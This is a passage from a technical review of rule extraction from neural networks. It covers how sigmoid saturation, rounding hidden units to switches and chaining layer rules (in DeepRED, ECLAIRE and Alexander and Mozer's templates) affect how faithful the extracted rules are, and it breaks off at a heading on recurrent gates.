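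Scaling up multiplies m and W by the same factor but leaves the distance needed unchanged, so any unit with a margin above zero will meet the saturation condition if the factor is large enough. The weight-4 unit needs a slope of about 2.1. Towell and Shavlik set the slope to 5.0 or more when they retrain thresholds in MofN. A slope of 5.0 is ample for the weight-4 unit, but Craven's five-input example needs about 5.6. That example has weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a threshold of 9. Its W is 18, but its margin is only 1 because its unequal weights leave some sums close to the threshold.

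In *Extracting Propositional Rules from Feed-forward Neural Networks*, Bader, Hölldobler and Mayer-Eichberger use this equivalence during training. They double all the weights from time to time and stop when doubling no longer raises the network's error significantly. This tests how steeper units affect the network's error but does not prove that each unit meets the saturation condition.

Only the product of slope and weights matters, so calling a network's sigmoids "steep" or "gentle" means little unless the size of its weights is also known. A slope of 1 can give nearly perfect switches if the weights are large, while units with a slope of 5 can work mostly in the middle of their range if the weights are small.

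Weight decay also works against saturation. It is commonly added to training to stop the network from fitting chance patterns, and it shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. If it shrinks the threshold by the same fraction, the effect is the same as lowering the slope. The 2-of-3 unit with weights of 12 stops meeting the saturation condition once its weights and threshold have shrunk by a little over 30%. If the threshold stays at 18 while the weights shrink, the rule changes. Below a weight of 9, two true conditions no longer reach the threshold, and "2 of (A, B, C)" becomes "A and B and C". In practice, training also counteracts the decay wherever shrinking a weight would raise the error, so the final size of the weight depends on both.

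### Networks built from rules

KBANN's heavy rule links have a similar effect in feedforward networks, but its many near-zero links can weaken it. If the 2-of-3 unit with weights of 12 also had 40 links with a weight of 0.1, one true condition could give a sum of 16 instead of 12. That would cut the margin from 6 to 2, and no value of e would then satisfy the saturation condition. Training then changes all the weights, both large and small.

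C-IL2P, which Garcez and Zaverucha introduced in 1999, also builds a network from rules, but with an explicit condition on its weights. Its hidden units represent AND and its output units represent OR, with activations between −1 and +1. França, Zaverucha and d’Avila Garcez (2013), in *Fast Relational Learning using Bottom Clause Propositionalization with Artificial Neural Networks*, explain that a unit counts as active only if its output is at least a chosen minimum, Amin. For a hidden unit that requires k conditions, every weight must have a size of at least

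(2/β) × ln((1 + Amin)/(1 − Amin)) / (k(Amin − 1) + Amin + 1)

where β is the slope. This is the saturation condition in another form, with Amin equal to 1 − 2e because the range is twice as long. The bottom of the fraction must be positive, so Amin has to exceed (k − 1)/(k + 1). That means 0.5 for three conditions and 0.8 for nine.

With three conditions, a slope of 1 and an Amin of 0.9, the smallest weight is 3.68. This is equivalent to 7.36 for activations between 0 and 1, where the saturation condition at the matching e of 0.05 would require 8.41. Active units can only fall short of +1 and inactive units can only exceed −1, so C-IL2P places the threshold midway between the lowest sum that should switch the unit on and the highest that should leave it off. This placement allows the smaller weight. As with KBANN, the formula describes the network before training.

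### Guarantees for trained networks

*Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks* (Garcez, Broda and Gabbay, 2001) addresses the harder case of a network that has already learned from examples. It proves that its extraction method is sound, meaning that the extracted rules are true of the network. For a class of networks it calls regular, it also proves that the method is complete, meaning that the rules leave nothing out. Neither result means that the network's hidden units are all close to switches.

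Bader and colleagues sketch how their own search for rules could use an idea from that work. They would count a unit as active only if its output is above one bound and inactive only if it is below another. To count as active, a unit would need a summed input large enough for its output to reach the upper bound. The search would use the two bounds in place of +1 and −1 when adding up a unit's inputs, much as the saturation condition allows for inputs that are off by e. They believe the rules would remain sound, but leave open whether the rules would be complete. A unit whose output falls between the bounds is neither active nor inactive, so the rules may not cover every input.

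Liu and colleagues give no condition on the weights, but they ran something close to the direct test. They trained sigmoid networks with ten inputs, two hidden units and one output on three known true-or-false functions. They rounded the weights and thresholds to whole numbers on a common scale and replaced every sigmoid with a step. For each function, they fixed between one and five of the inputs, set the rest at random, and calculated the probability that the step network's output was 1.

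Fourteen of the 15 probabilities matched those of the original function to the reported precision. The exception was 0.8828, where the function gives 0.8926, a net difference of five inputs out of 512. This error probably arose because the trained network had learned the function slightly wrong, not because steps had replaced its sigmoids. When Liu and colleagues estimated the same probability by running the sigmoid network on random inputs, the average was 0.8802, which is closer to the step network's figure than to the function's.

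This is encouraging evidence for the Boolean reading, but the case was easy because each network had only two hidden units, which left few errors to add up at the output. The probabilities can also match when individual answers have changed, if as many switch from 0 to 1 as from 1 to 0.

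## How does a half-on unit produce a wrong rule, and how does the error grow through layers?

Treating hidden units as switches can do far more harm than it did in Liu and colleagues' networks. The network below has only two hidden units, both with small weights, yet the rule extracted from it is wrong on a quarter of all possible inputs. In a deeper network, other rules would build on that mistake.

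### Four inputs and two half-on units

The inputs x1 to x4 are each 0 or 1. One hidden unit reads the first pair and the other reads the second pair:

h1 = logistic(0.8x1 + 0.8x2 − 1.2)

h2 = logistic(0.8x3 + 0.8x4 − 1.2)

Each hidden unit has two weights of 0.8, a threshold of 1.2 and a slope of 1. It outputs 0.231 when neither input is on, 0.401 when one is on and 0.599 when both are on. The output unit is on when h1 + h2 exceeds 0.75.

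Under the Boolean reading, h1 becomes "x1 and x2", because its weighted sum exceeds 1.2 only when both inputs are on. Likewise, h2 becomes "x3 and x4". If the hidden units could output only 0 or 1, either alone would exceed 0.75, so the output becomes "h1 or h2". Substituting the hidden units' rules gives "(x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4)".

| Inputs on in each pair | Hidden outputs | h1 + h2 | Network | Rule | Number of inputs |
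|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.231, 0.231 | 0.46 | off | false | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.401, 0.231 | 0.63 | off | false | 4 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.401, 0.401 | 0.80 | on | false | 4 |
| 2 and 0 | 0.599, 0.231 | 0.83 | on | true | 2 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.599, 0.401 | 1.00 | on | true | 4 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.599, 0.599 | 1.20 | on | true | 1 |

The rule fails when exactly one input is on in each pair. Both hidden units then output 0.401, which the rule counts as 0. Together they supply 0.80, which is enough to switch the output on. The network computes "at least 2 of (x1, x2, x3, x4)".

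The rule misses four of the eleven cases in which the network is on. Whenever the rule is true, the network is on, so checking only those cases would not reveal the error.

The rule's fidelity over all 16 inputs is 75%, but its fidelity on a real data set depends on which inputs occur there. If x1 always equalled x2 and x3 always equalled x4, the four inputs on which the rule and the network disagree would never appear, and fidelity would be 100%.

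Checking how well the rule fits the weights would not help either. Alexander and Mozer suggest comparing a unit's weights with the ideal weights for the nearest M-of-N rule and expressing the squared difference as a percentage. Recoded for inputs of −1 and +1, h1 has two weights of 0.4 and a threshold of 0.4. These exactly match the ideal values for "2 of 2", so the difference would be 0%. Only their other check, which tests whether the weights are large enough, would reveal the problem.

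### What a steeper curve does to this network

Raising the hidden units' slope from 1 to 5 makes the extracted rule, "(x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4)", exact, but it does so by changing the network. One input on in each pair now gives 0.119 + 0.119, or 0.24, which is well below 0.75. Two inputs on in the same pair give 0.881 + 0.002, or 0.88, which is above it. The network now classifies the four inputs on which the rule was wrong the same way the rule does.

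The network's answers change after only a small increase in the sigmoid's slope, once it passes about 1.28. If someone steepened the units and then measured the rule's fidelity against the steepened network, they would get 100%, even though the rule still matched the original network on only 75% of inputs.

Adjusting the output threshold afterwards can correct the network's output but not the extracted rule. At a slope of 5, a threshold of 0.2 restores "at least 2 of 4", because one input on in each pair gives 0.24 and a single input on gives only 0.12. The network's output then depends on the difference between hidden outputs of 0.119 and 0.002, but the Boolean reading treats both as 0 and so produces the same wrong rule.

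Each hidden unit's output has to distinguish three cases (none, one or both of its inputs on), but a switch has only two values. Lowering both hidden thresholds so that each unit turns on when at least one of its two inputs is on, and requiring both units to be on, would reduce the errors from four to two. No choice of thresholds removes all the errors as long as each unit is a switch that receives only one pair of inputs.

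### When the rule is true and the network is off

Rounding can also cause errors of commission, in which the rule is true but the network's unit is off. Suppose a unit receives two hidden outputs through weights of 4 and 4 and has a threshold of 6. The Boolean rule is that the unit is on when both hidden units are on, since 4 + 4 exceeds 6. If the hidden outputs are 0.6 and 0.8, both count as on, but the real sum is 2.4 + 3.2, or 5.6, so the unit stays off.

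With positive weights, rounding a hidden unit's output down causes omissions and rounding it up causes commissions. Negative weights reverse this. For example, if a hidden unit outputs 0.4 and its weight to the next unit is −4, rounding the output down to 0 removes 1.6 of inhibition, so the rule for the next unit may be true when that unit is off.

### How an error changes from one layer to the next

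One way to follow a rounding error is to round the outputs of a single hidden layer and leave every later layer as it was. Suppose this changes each input to the next layer by at most e. A unit's weighted sum then changes by at most We, where W is again the total size of its weights. The change in its output is at most We times the greatest steepness of its curve, which for a logistic unit is s/4. So an error of e can become an error of up to

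(s/4)We

after one layer. With W = 8 and s = 1, the limit doubles each time. An error of 0.05 can become 0.1 after one layer, 0.2 after two and 0.4 after three. The true worst case after three layers is slightly smaller, about 0.37, because the curve flattens away from its midpoint. Even so, an error that began as a small fraction of a unit's range now covers more than a third of it.

Saturated units shrink errors instead. If a unit has the same W of 8 and an output of 0.99, an error of 0.05 in every input can lower its sum by 0.4, but its output falls only to about 0.985. If the next layer is saturated too, the remaining error of 0.005 shrinks to about 0.0004. For W = 8 and s = 1, a unit can enlarge a small error only if its output is between about 0.15 and 0.85, and otherwise shrinks it. Because errors shrink at each saturated layer, the saturation condition can protect a network of any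 depth.

The doubling also requires every input error to push the sum the same way. Suppose a unit has eight weights of 1, and each input is off by 0.05 in a random direction. The typical error in the sum is then √8 × 0.05, or about 0.14, compared with 0.4 if all the errors pushed the same way. At the steepest part of the curve, that changes the output by only about 0.035, which is less than the original error. This cancellation may protect many networks whose weights seem large enough to amplify errors. It does not help when the errors push the sum the same way, as in the four-input network, where both hidden outputs are rounded down from 0.401.

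A full Boolean reading is more abrupt because it rounds the units in every layer. Errors in a unit's inputs disappear unless they push its sum across the threshold. If they do, the next layer receives a 0 instead of a 1, or a 1 instead of a 0.

### Mistakes in rules that contain other rules

Once a rule has the wrong truth value, every rule that uses it is at risk, even if no further rounding takes place. Suppose a larger network contains two copies of the four-input network, each with its own inputs, and the copies' outputs are exactly 0 or 1. Each copy's extracted rule is wrong on 25% of its inputs. How often the final rule is wrong depends on how the network combines the two outputs:

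| The larger network is on when | Final rule wrong on |
|---|---|
| at least one copy is on | 22% of inputs |
| both copies are on | 28% of inputs |
| exactly one copy is on | 37.5% of inputs |

If the final rule combines the two copies with "at least one", a mistake about one copy doesn't change the answer when the rule for the other copy is true. With "both", an omission in either rule can make the final rule miss a case. With "exactly one", a mistake in only one rule always changes the answer, but mistakes in both at once cancel out.

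The risk of error grows with the number of rules involved. If a final answer relies on ten rules, each right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all ten are right only about 60% of the time (0.95 to the power 10). Mistakes in real networks are unlikely to be independent, so the figure could be anywhere from 50%, if no two rules ever fail on the same input, to 95%, if all ten always fail together.

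The final answer can still be correct when some of the ten conditions are wrong. If the answer depends on whether an odd number of them are true, any even number of mistakes cancels out. In that case, if the mistakes are independent, the answer is right about 67% of the time.

Rounding error comes from replacing a unit's graded output with 0 or 1. Chaining error comes from using an imperfect rule as a condition in another rule. Even without rounding, a rule can be wrong because someone pruned it, because the search stopped early or because there were too few examples.

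*Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks* (Odense, 2019) divides the causes further, into three types of error. Compression error comes from mapping continuous values to discrete ones, including by rounding. Complexity error comes from limiting how complicated a rule may be, and structural error comes from the search method or the form of rule it allows. All three can make a rule wrong within a single layer, and chaining the rules together then passes the mistake to higher layers.

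Chaining rules can also introduce a mismatch between layers. Odense gives the example of a unit that counts as true above 0.5 in the rule extracted for it, but only above 0.7 in the next layer's rules. An output of 0.6 is then true in the unit's own rule and false in the next layer's. Rules for different layers can be joined only if they use the same threshold for each unit.

### Why early tests say little about depth

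In 1995 Thrun warned that approximate rule extraction "can suffer from cumulative errors" in deep networks. He gave this as a reason to use his own method, which checks each rule against the whole network instead of joining rules for separate units. He did not measure the effect, and his robot-arm network had only one hidden layer of five units, so it could not have shown how errors build up over many layers.

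Zilke, in *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks*, reviewed the existing methods and found that most authors had considered only networks with one hidden layer. He knew of no extraction method that had been explicitly tested on a deep network. In 2023, El Mekkaoui and colleagues found that most of the methods they reviewed were for networks with at most three hidden layers.

Towell and Shavlik's promoter network is a partial exception, because its intermediate conclusions fed into one another. But their fidelity figures do not separate mistakes that began in a layer from those that came from the rules below it.

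A network with one hidden layer still combines the hidden units' rules into the output's rule, so a test on one could reveal the four-input network's error. But the test cannot show whether a mistake fades or spreads over several more steps. It was therefore reasonable to worry that errors would compound, but for years that worry was based mostly on argument.

### DeepRED

Zilke designed DeepRED to fill this gap. It extends CRED, a method for networks with one hidden layer, and relies on C4.5, a standard program for building decision trees. For each class, it works backwards from the output:

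1. Run the training examples through the network and record every hidden unit's output.
2. Build a tree that predicts the network's answer from the outputs of the last hidden layer. Its tests have forms such as "h2 > 0.5".
3. For each test in that tree, build another tree that predicts whether the test is true from the layer below. Repeat this until the trees use only the network's inputs.
4. Turn the trees into rules and substitute them into one another, starting at the output. After each substitution, delete contradictory rules and redundant conditions.

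DeepRED's trees can split a hidden unit's output at several thresholds, chosen to fit the examples, so the method does not assume that units are on or off. On the four-input network, with all 16 inputs as examples and fully grown trees, the first tree would give three rules: the output is on if h1 exceeds about 0.5, if h2 exceeds about 0.5, or if both exceed about 0.3. The next trees would translate "h1 > 0.5" into "x1 and x2" and "h1 > 0.3" into "x1 or x2", and do the same for h2 with x3 and x4. Substitution then gives six rules, one for each pair of inputs, which together are exactly equivalent to "at least 2 of 4".

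Extra cuts can therefore remove the rounding error, but DeepRED still has to chain its trees. C4.5 usually stops before a tree is perfect, so each tree only approximates the layer it describes. Zilke applies Thrun's warning to his own method. Some units are also hard to describe with trees. A threshold unit can test whether one number is at least as large as another, but a tree that tests one number at a time might need a separate cut for every training example.

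Substitution also makes the rule set grow. If a rule has five conditions and each can be true in four ways, replacing the conditions produces 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Zilke ran DeepRED 141 times on five networks, with limits of 24 hours and about 10 gigabytes of memory. About 46% of the runs failed, and every run that ran out of memory did so while merging rules.

DeepRED's best result came from a network that Zilke built by hand, with eight inputs and several hidden layers. The network's output was on when an odd number of inputs were on. With all 150 training examples, DeepRED's rules matched the network on every one of the 106 test inputs. C4.5, trained directly on the network's inputs and outputs, did no better than guessing.

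This shows that chaining through many layers need not cause errors. But the network was an easy case. Each unit computed a simple function of two inputs, and Zilke had given the network weights of 7 and −7, which, with logistic units, put every first-layer output within 0.05 of 0 or 1.

González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017), in *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, tried to repeat the result with networks of the same shape. They connected every unit to every unit in the next layer and trained the weights with backpropagation. When they extracted rules from only some of the inputs, accuracy on the rest never exceeded 50%, and using more examples lowered it. Most of the logic lay between the inputs and the first hidden layer, where the rules fitted the training examples too closely. The failure therefore seems to have started in one layer, without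 many small errors having to build up.

González and colleagues retrained networks to make their hidden units saturate and added a pruning step to DeepRED to limit the spread of errors. This step changes an intermediate rule only if the change makes that rule more accurate. They note that simplifying an intermediate rule in a chain too much may damage the final rules, and that the damage becomes visible only at the end.

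One test used a network with just two hidden layers, trained to tell handwritten zeros from other digits. DeepRED, which follows the network's internal structure, produced one rule set with 94% fidelity and 120,426 conditions. C4.5 used only the network's inputs and outputs and reached about the same fidelity with eight conditions.

### Measuring each layer separately

In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) measured how well M-of-N rules could describe each layer separately. They tested each layer's rules using the network's own outputs from the previous layer as inputs, so errors in the rules for earlier layers could not affect the results.

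They first cut each unit's output at the single value that split the examples most informatively. They then ranked the unit's inputs by weight and tried every M-of-N rule built from the top input, the top two, and so on. A complexity penalty let them trade accuracy for shorter rules.

On a small network trained to rate cars, the rules for the first hidden layer were about 90.3% accurate, and those for the second were 98.6% accurate. Chaining the rules could lower accuracy considerably. If a second-layer rule named three first-layer units, and all the mistakes were independent, all four rules would be right only about 73% of the time. Odense and d'Avila Garcez do not report the accuracy of the joined rules. Testing the second-layer rules once with the network's first-layer outputs and once with the first-layer rules' outputs would separate the second-layer rules' own errors from those passed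 on by the first layer.

On larger image-recognition networks, they found simple rules for the last layer that were 98.7% accurate for handwritten digits and 99.9% accurate for photographs of faces. The inner layers often had no rules that were both short and accurate. In the third layer of their digit networks, many inputs seemed too weak individually to include in a rule but had a noticeable effect together. These inputs resemble the weak links that Towell and Shavlik blamed for many of their errors. Leaving them out can make a rule wrong even when hidden outputs aren't rounded.

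Saturation seemed to help when Odense and d'Avila Garcez compared a network that used the hyperbolic tangent in its first two layers with one that used ReLU units, which output 0 for a negative sum and the sum itself for a positive one. The lowest error they could reach was about the same in both, but they could make the tangent network's rules much simpler before accuracy fell. They suggest that saturation leaves fewer inputs that matter only slightly, but they did not test this explanation directly.

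Odense also proves that errors do not have to accumulate. For any feedforward network with continuous outputs, dividing each unit's range finely enough brings the fidelity of the complete rule set as close to 100% as desired. The proof proceeds layer by layer, making the error tiny in the first layer and then in the next. However, finer divisions can make the rule set much larger. Dividing each of ten units into four intervals instead of two raises the number of combinations from 1,024 to more than a million.

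### Avoiding the long chain

*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) proposed ECLAIRE, a method that avoids "nesting multiple sequential approximations". For each hidden layer separately, ECLAIRE learns rules that predict the network's final answer from that layer's outputs. It then learns to predict, directly from the network's inputs, when all the conditions in each rule are true. The resulting rules from all the layers vote on the answer. Each final rule depends on only two successive approximations, however deep the network is.

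They compared ECLAIRE with two methods that chain rules through every layer. One was DeepRED, using C5.0, a newer version of C4.5. The other was REM-D, a more efficient relative of DeepRED. They also tested C5.0 as a black-box method. These are the average fidelities, in per cent:

| Task | Hidden layers | DeepRED | REM-D | ECLAIRE | Black-box C5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours, receptor type | 2 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 94.7 | 93.0 |
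| Breast tumours, tissue type | 2 | 89.3 | 89.4 | 89.4 | 89.3 |
| Letter recognition | 2 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 55.7 | 60.3 |
| Exclusive-or | 3 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 91.4 | 53.0 |
| MAGIC (particle physics) | 3 | 81.0 | 81.1 | 87.4 | 85.4 |
| MiniBooNE (particle physics) | 5 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 94.6 | 94.1 |

ECLAIRE matched or beat both chained methods on every task. Except on letter recognition, its lead was also larger on the deeper networks: at most 2.4 points over REM-D with two hidden layers, and 7.3 points with five. Errors that compound from layer to layer would produce this pattern.

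Heavy pruning could also produce low fidelity. The chained methods often ran for more than six hours or generated too many rules, so Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues made these methods' trees much coarser on the large data sets. On MiniBooNE, REM-D's trees could divide a group of examples only if it contained at least 2.5% of the training set, compared with 0.08% for ECLAIRE. On letter recognition, the minimum for both chained methods was 30% of the training set, although there were 26 letters to tell apart. Their fidelity of about 4% is what guessing would give, so it is weak evidence about how errors build up.

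The black-box results also suggest that looking inside the network helps on some tasks and hurts on others. C5.0 alone beat both chained methods on four of the six tasks. On exclusive-or, it found no useful rule, while the chained methods reached 88%. Only two of the ten inputs mattered in that task, and neither was informative without the other. The hidden layers had already combined them, which more than made up for any losses from chaining.

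Chaining also made the number of rules unstable. On exclusive-or, REM-D produced an average of 3,337 rules with a standard deviation of 6,281, while ECLAIRE produced an average of 87 with a standard deviation of 16. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues think this happens because slightly different training examples can produce quite different trees. A method that replaces each condition separately has to combine all the replacements, so differences in the number of rules multiply.

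Researchers still extract rules between neighbouring layers. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026), which turns a network into a logic program, uses C5.0 to describe each layer's units in terms of the previous layer's.

The receptor-type task is probably the fairest test of how much chaining hurts performance, because ECLAIRE and both chained methods used the same minimum of five examples. ECLAIRE led by 2.4 percentage points. Shorter chains may not explain all of that lead, because ECLAIRE also combines votes from several layers, which can correct mistakes that a single set of rules would make.

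## Where did trained networks break the assumption, and how was this measured?

Fidelity scores compare only final answers, so checking whether hidden units were half-on requires examining the units themselves. Alexander and Mozer's extraction method includes two such checks.

### Fitting an ideal rule to a unit

The method compares a unit's weights with the ideal weights for many M-of-N rules and picks the closest match. Alexander and Mozer call each ideal pattern a template. A template has N weights of size p and a threshold of (2M − N − 1)p.

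A unit with 10 inputs could compute 393,660 M-of-N rules, and one with 20 inputs could compute more than 46 billion. But for any choice of M and N, only one template can be the closest to the unit. Its nonzero weights must be on the N links with the largest real weights and have the same signs as those weights. Its threshold cannot have the opposite sign to the unit's real threshold, which rules out about half the choices of M. These constraints leave 30 templates for 10 inputs and 110 for 20. The shortcut does not work for inputs of 0 and 1, which need many more templates.

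Each template still needs a value for p. The best value, p*, makes the squared distance between the template and the real weights as small as possible. With c standing for 2M − N − 1, it is

p* = (total size of the N largest weights + c × threshold) / (N + c²)

Suppose a unit has weights of 5, 0.4, −4.6 and 5.5 and a threshold of 0.6. The closest template is "2 of (I1, not I3, I4)", for which c is 0, so p* is (5 + 4.6 + 5.5)/3, or about 5.03.

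This fit gives two checks. The first is the extraction error, which is the squared distance between the template and the unit, as a percentage of the sum of the unit's squared weights and threshold. Here it is 1.2%, so the rule describes the weights well. The second is the size of p*, because when p* is small, the output may not be close to either end of its range.

### What p* implies about the output

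If a unit matches its template exactly, the weighted sums closest to its threshold are p* away. When the output is the logistic curve rescaled to run from −1 to +1, its absolute value at that distance is tanh(p*/2), which is about 0.99 for a p* of 5.2 and about 0.50 for a p* of 1.1.

Whether 0.50 is good enough depends on the next unit. If that unit computes an M-of-N rule with equal weights and its threshold halfway between two counts, it can tolerate any input error below 1/(2N) on the 0-to-1 scale. This sets a limit on how many hidden units the next rule can name before rounding their outputs might change its answer:

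| p* of the hidden units | Output, −1 to +1 | Output, 0 to 1 | Most hidden units the next rule can safely name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 2.72 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 8 |
| 5.2 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 91 |

In the four-input network that gave a wrong rule, the hidden units have a p* of 0.4, and the output depends on two of them.

The table's estimates are too optimistic for units that only roughly match their templates. In the example with a p* of 5.03, the unit's actual margin is only 3.1. This margin occurs when the conditions on I1 and I3 are true, the condition on I4 is false, and the weak second input lowers the sum. The output is then 0.91, not the 0.99 expected from p*. The extraction error of only 1.2% does not reveal this gap because it averages over all the weights, while the margin depends on the worst combination of inputs.

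Alexander and Mozer first tested the method on small logic problems, training each network on every possible input. These are averages over ten networks per problem:

| Problem | Input, hidden and output units | p*, hidden | p*, output | Extraction error, hidden | Extraction error, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rule with one exception | 4, 2, 1 | 2.72 | 6.15 | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Exclusive-or, with direct links from input to output | 2, 1, 1 | 5.68 | 4.40 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
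| Exclusive-or, without direct links | 2, 2, 1 | 4.34 | 5.68 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Negation, with a penalty | 4, 3, 4 | 5.40 | 5.17 | 0.2% | 2.2% |

The extracted rules were right on every input in all four problems. In the network for a rule with one exception, an average p* of 2.72 means that hidden outputs could be as small as 0.88, well short of 1. The output rule included only two hidden units, so there was still plenty of room for error. Because 2.72 is an average, some units may have had a smaller p*.

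### The negation problem

In the negation problem, one of the four inputs determines whether the others appear at the outputs unchanged or negated. The network has three hidden units, four output units, and direct links from inputs to outputs. There are 16 input patterns, so a complete set of rules must produce 64 correct output values.

Alexander and Mozer scored their rules by whole patterns, and the rules got all 16 right. This test is stricter than counting output values, because rules with one wrong output in every pattern would get 75% of the values right but no whole patterns.

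Negation was the only one of the four logic problems for which they added a penalty on intermediate activations to the error that training tries to reduce. A simple penalty of this kind, for a hidden unit with output o, is

1 − o²

This is 1 when the output is at the midpoint, 0, and falls to 0 when the output reaches −1 or +1.

The formula also shows that the penalty pushes a unit's weighted sum away from the threshold with a force proportional to o(1 − o²). The force is zero at the midpoint, greatest when the output is about 0.58 in size, and close to zero when the output is near −1 or 1. Because the penalty pushes a unit further toward whichever side of the threshold it is already on, a strong penalty from the start could commit units to one side before they had learned anything useful.

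With the penalty, the hidden units' p* averaged 5.40, which corresponds to outputs of about 0.99 in magnitude. Networks can therefore solve negation with hidden units that are close to switches. All of these networks were trained with the penalty, so the result does not show that ordinary training would have left those units partly active.

### When the unit is a switch but the rule is still poor

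Alexander and Mozer also tested the method on the three MONK's problems and on three sets of real data. They compared the network's accuracy on new examples with that of the rules:

| Task | Hidden units | Network | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONK's 1 | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| MONK's 2 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| MONK's 3 | 0 | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| Promoters | 0 | 94.2% | 87.6% |
| Congressional voting | 0 | 95.7% | 95.9% |
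| Breast tumours | 3 | 95.8% | 95.2% |

In the second MONK's problem, an example is positive if exactly two of its six attributes have their first value. One hidden unit learned "at least 2 of 6" and the other "at least 3 of 6". The output was on when the "at least 2" rule was true and the "at least 3" rule was false. These rules are easy to read. Alexander and Mozer trained the networks for this problem and the first MONK's problem with weight decay on the hidden units.

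A unit that is close to a switch can still have many unequal weights that fit no short rule. Weight decay can help by shrinking links that contribute little, although it also makes units less like switches. In the second problem, the network could probably lose some saturation without harm, because the output rule needed only two hidden units.

The voting task was to classify members of Congress as Democrats or Republicans from 16 of their votes. A low p* signals a possible problem only for units whose values are passed to other units. This network had no hidden units, so even a low p* would have done no harm.

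The voting rules were as accurate as the network, but the two could have disagreed on up to 8.4% of the examples if they never made a mistake on the same example.

The largest gap in the table, 6.6 points, comes from the promoter network, which also had no hidden units, so treating hidden units as switches cannot have caused any of it. The loss came from simplifying all 228 weights into a single M-of-N rule. The breast-tumour network had three hidden units and lost only 0.6 points. Some errors from rounding the hidden outputs may not show up in that figure, because Alexander and Mozer extracted the hidden units' rules first and then briefly retrained the output unit before extracting its rule, which could correct some of those errors.

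### Other ways to put a number on saturation

Calculating p* requires a template, so it suits only units that resemble M-of-N rules. Other measures ignore the weights and summarise a unit's outputs on a set of examples.

The simplest measure of saturation is the share of outputs near an end of the range, for example below 0.1 or above 0.9. Another is the average distance from the midpoint. Rakitianskaia and Engelbrecht (2015) proposed a measure of this second kind, ranging from 0 to 1, in *Measuring saturation in neural networks*. *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2022) describes the calculation. The outputs are rescaled to run from −1 to +1, sorted into bins of equal width, and averaged within each bin. The measure is the average of the absolute values of these bin averages, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin. Ten bins are usually enough.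 With any even number of bins, no bin contains both positive and negative values, so the result is the average distance from the midpoint.

Another measure is how flat the curve is where a unit operates. *The proton structure one mode at a time* (2026), which analyses networks that fit data about the inside of the proton, calculates this for a layer as 1 minus the average slope of the hyperbolic tangent. The slope at output o is 1 − o², the same quantity as in the penalty above, so the measure equals the average of o².

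The measures can rank units quite differently. In this table, the first two units receive every combination of their inputs equally often:

| Unit | Outputs within 0.1 of an end | Average distance from midpoint | One minus average slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit from the four-input network | 0% | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 2-of-3 unit with weights of 4 | 25% | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Outputs spread evenly over the range | 20% | 0.50 | 0.33 |
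| Half the outputs at the ends, half at the midpoint | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Output always exactly 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Only a quarter of the 2-of-3 unit's outputs are near 0 or 1, hardly more than if they were spread evenly. The unit can still safely be read as a switch in a single hidden layer that feeds another unit of the same kind. The average distance describes it better, but is the same for evenly spread outputs as for outputs divided between the two ends and the midpoint. A unit that is always on gets a perfect score on every measure, although its rule is just "always true".

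None of these numbers depends on the next unit's weights or threshold, so none can show that a rule is right. They are more useful for finding units to examine more closely.

Most of the people who developed these saturation measures wanted to detect saturation because it slows learning, whereas someone extracting rules would welcome it. Ben Braiek and Khomh use Rakitianskaia and Engelbrecht's measure in a debugging tool, which counts a unit as saturated when the measure reaches about 0.95 and raises an alarm if more than half the units in a layer are saturated.

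*Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) likewise treats saturated units as effectively dead. It counts a hyperbolic tangent unit as saturated when its output is close to −1 or +1, and a ReLU unit when its output is near zero. A ReLU unit's output has no upper limit, so the unit can be clearly off but has no fully on state.

Saturation also depends on the examples. In the proton networks, larger weights produced more saturation, but mainly on examples where one of the inputs was very large. The same unit can therefore act almost like a switch on some examples and give graded outputs on others.

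### Histograms of deep networks

In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) trained networks with up to five hidden layers of 1,000 units each to recognise shapes in small images. At different times during training, they recorded the hidden activations on the same 300 test images. They tracked these activations using averages and histograms, which avoid reducing a unit's behaviour to one number.

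In a network with four hidden layers of logistic units, the outputs of the last hidden layer quickly fell to almost 0, while those of the other layers stayed above 0.5 on average. The last layer began to leave saturation only after about 100 epochs, and in a network with five hidden layers it stayed saturated.

Glorot and Bengio suggest that the hidden units' outputs are of little use early in training, so the network relies on the output layer's biases and learns to suppress the hidden signals. Suppressing a logistic unit's signal means pushing it to 0, the bottom of its range. These units would pass any test of saturation, but they were saturated because their outputs were of little use. A rule extracted from such a layer would be a list of statements that are almost always false.

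Hyperbolic tangent units behaved differently because their output range is centered on 0. The first hidden layer saturated first, then the second, and so on upwards. Glorot and Bengio could not explain this order. By the end of training, the outputs clustered mostly near −1 and +1 or around 0.

A mixture of outputs at both ends of the range and around 0 makes rule extraction awkward. Outputs at the ends can be read as true or false, but those around 0 fit neither reading, and a tiny change can move them across the midpoint. If a unit uses all three levels, a single threshold must either split the middle group or merge it with one of the others. But the histograms combine all the units in a layer, so they do not show whether individual units used three levels or whether some units were saturated and others inactive.

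With softsign, a similar curve that approaches its limits more slowly, many outputs ended up between 0.6 and 0.8 or between -0.8 and -0.6. On the same task, a small change to the curve was thus enough to move trained units away from the limits.

### Gates in recurrent networks

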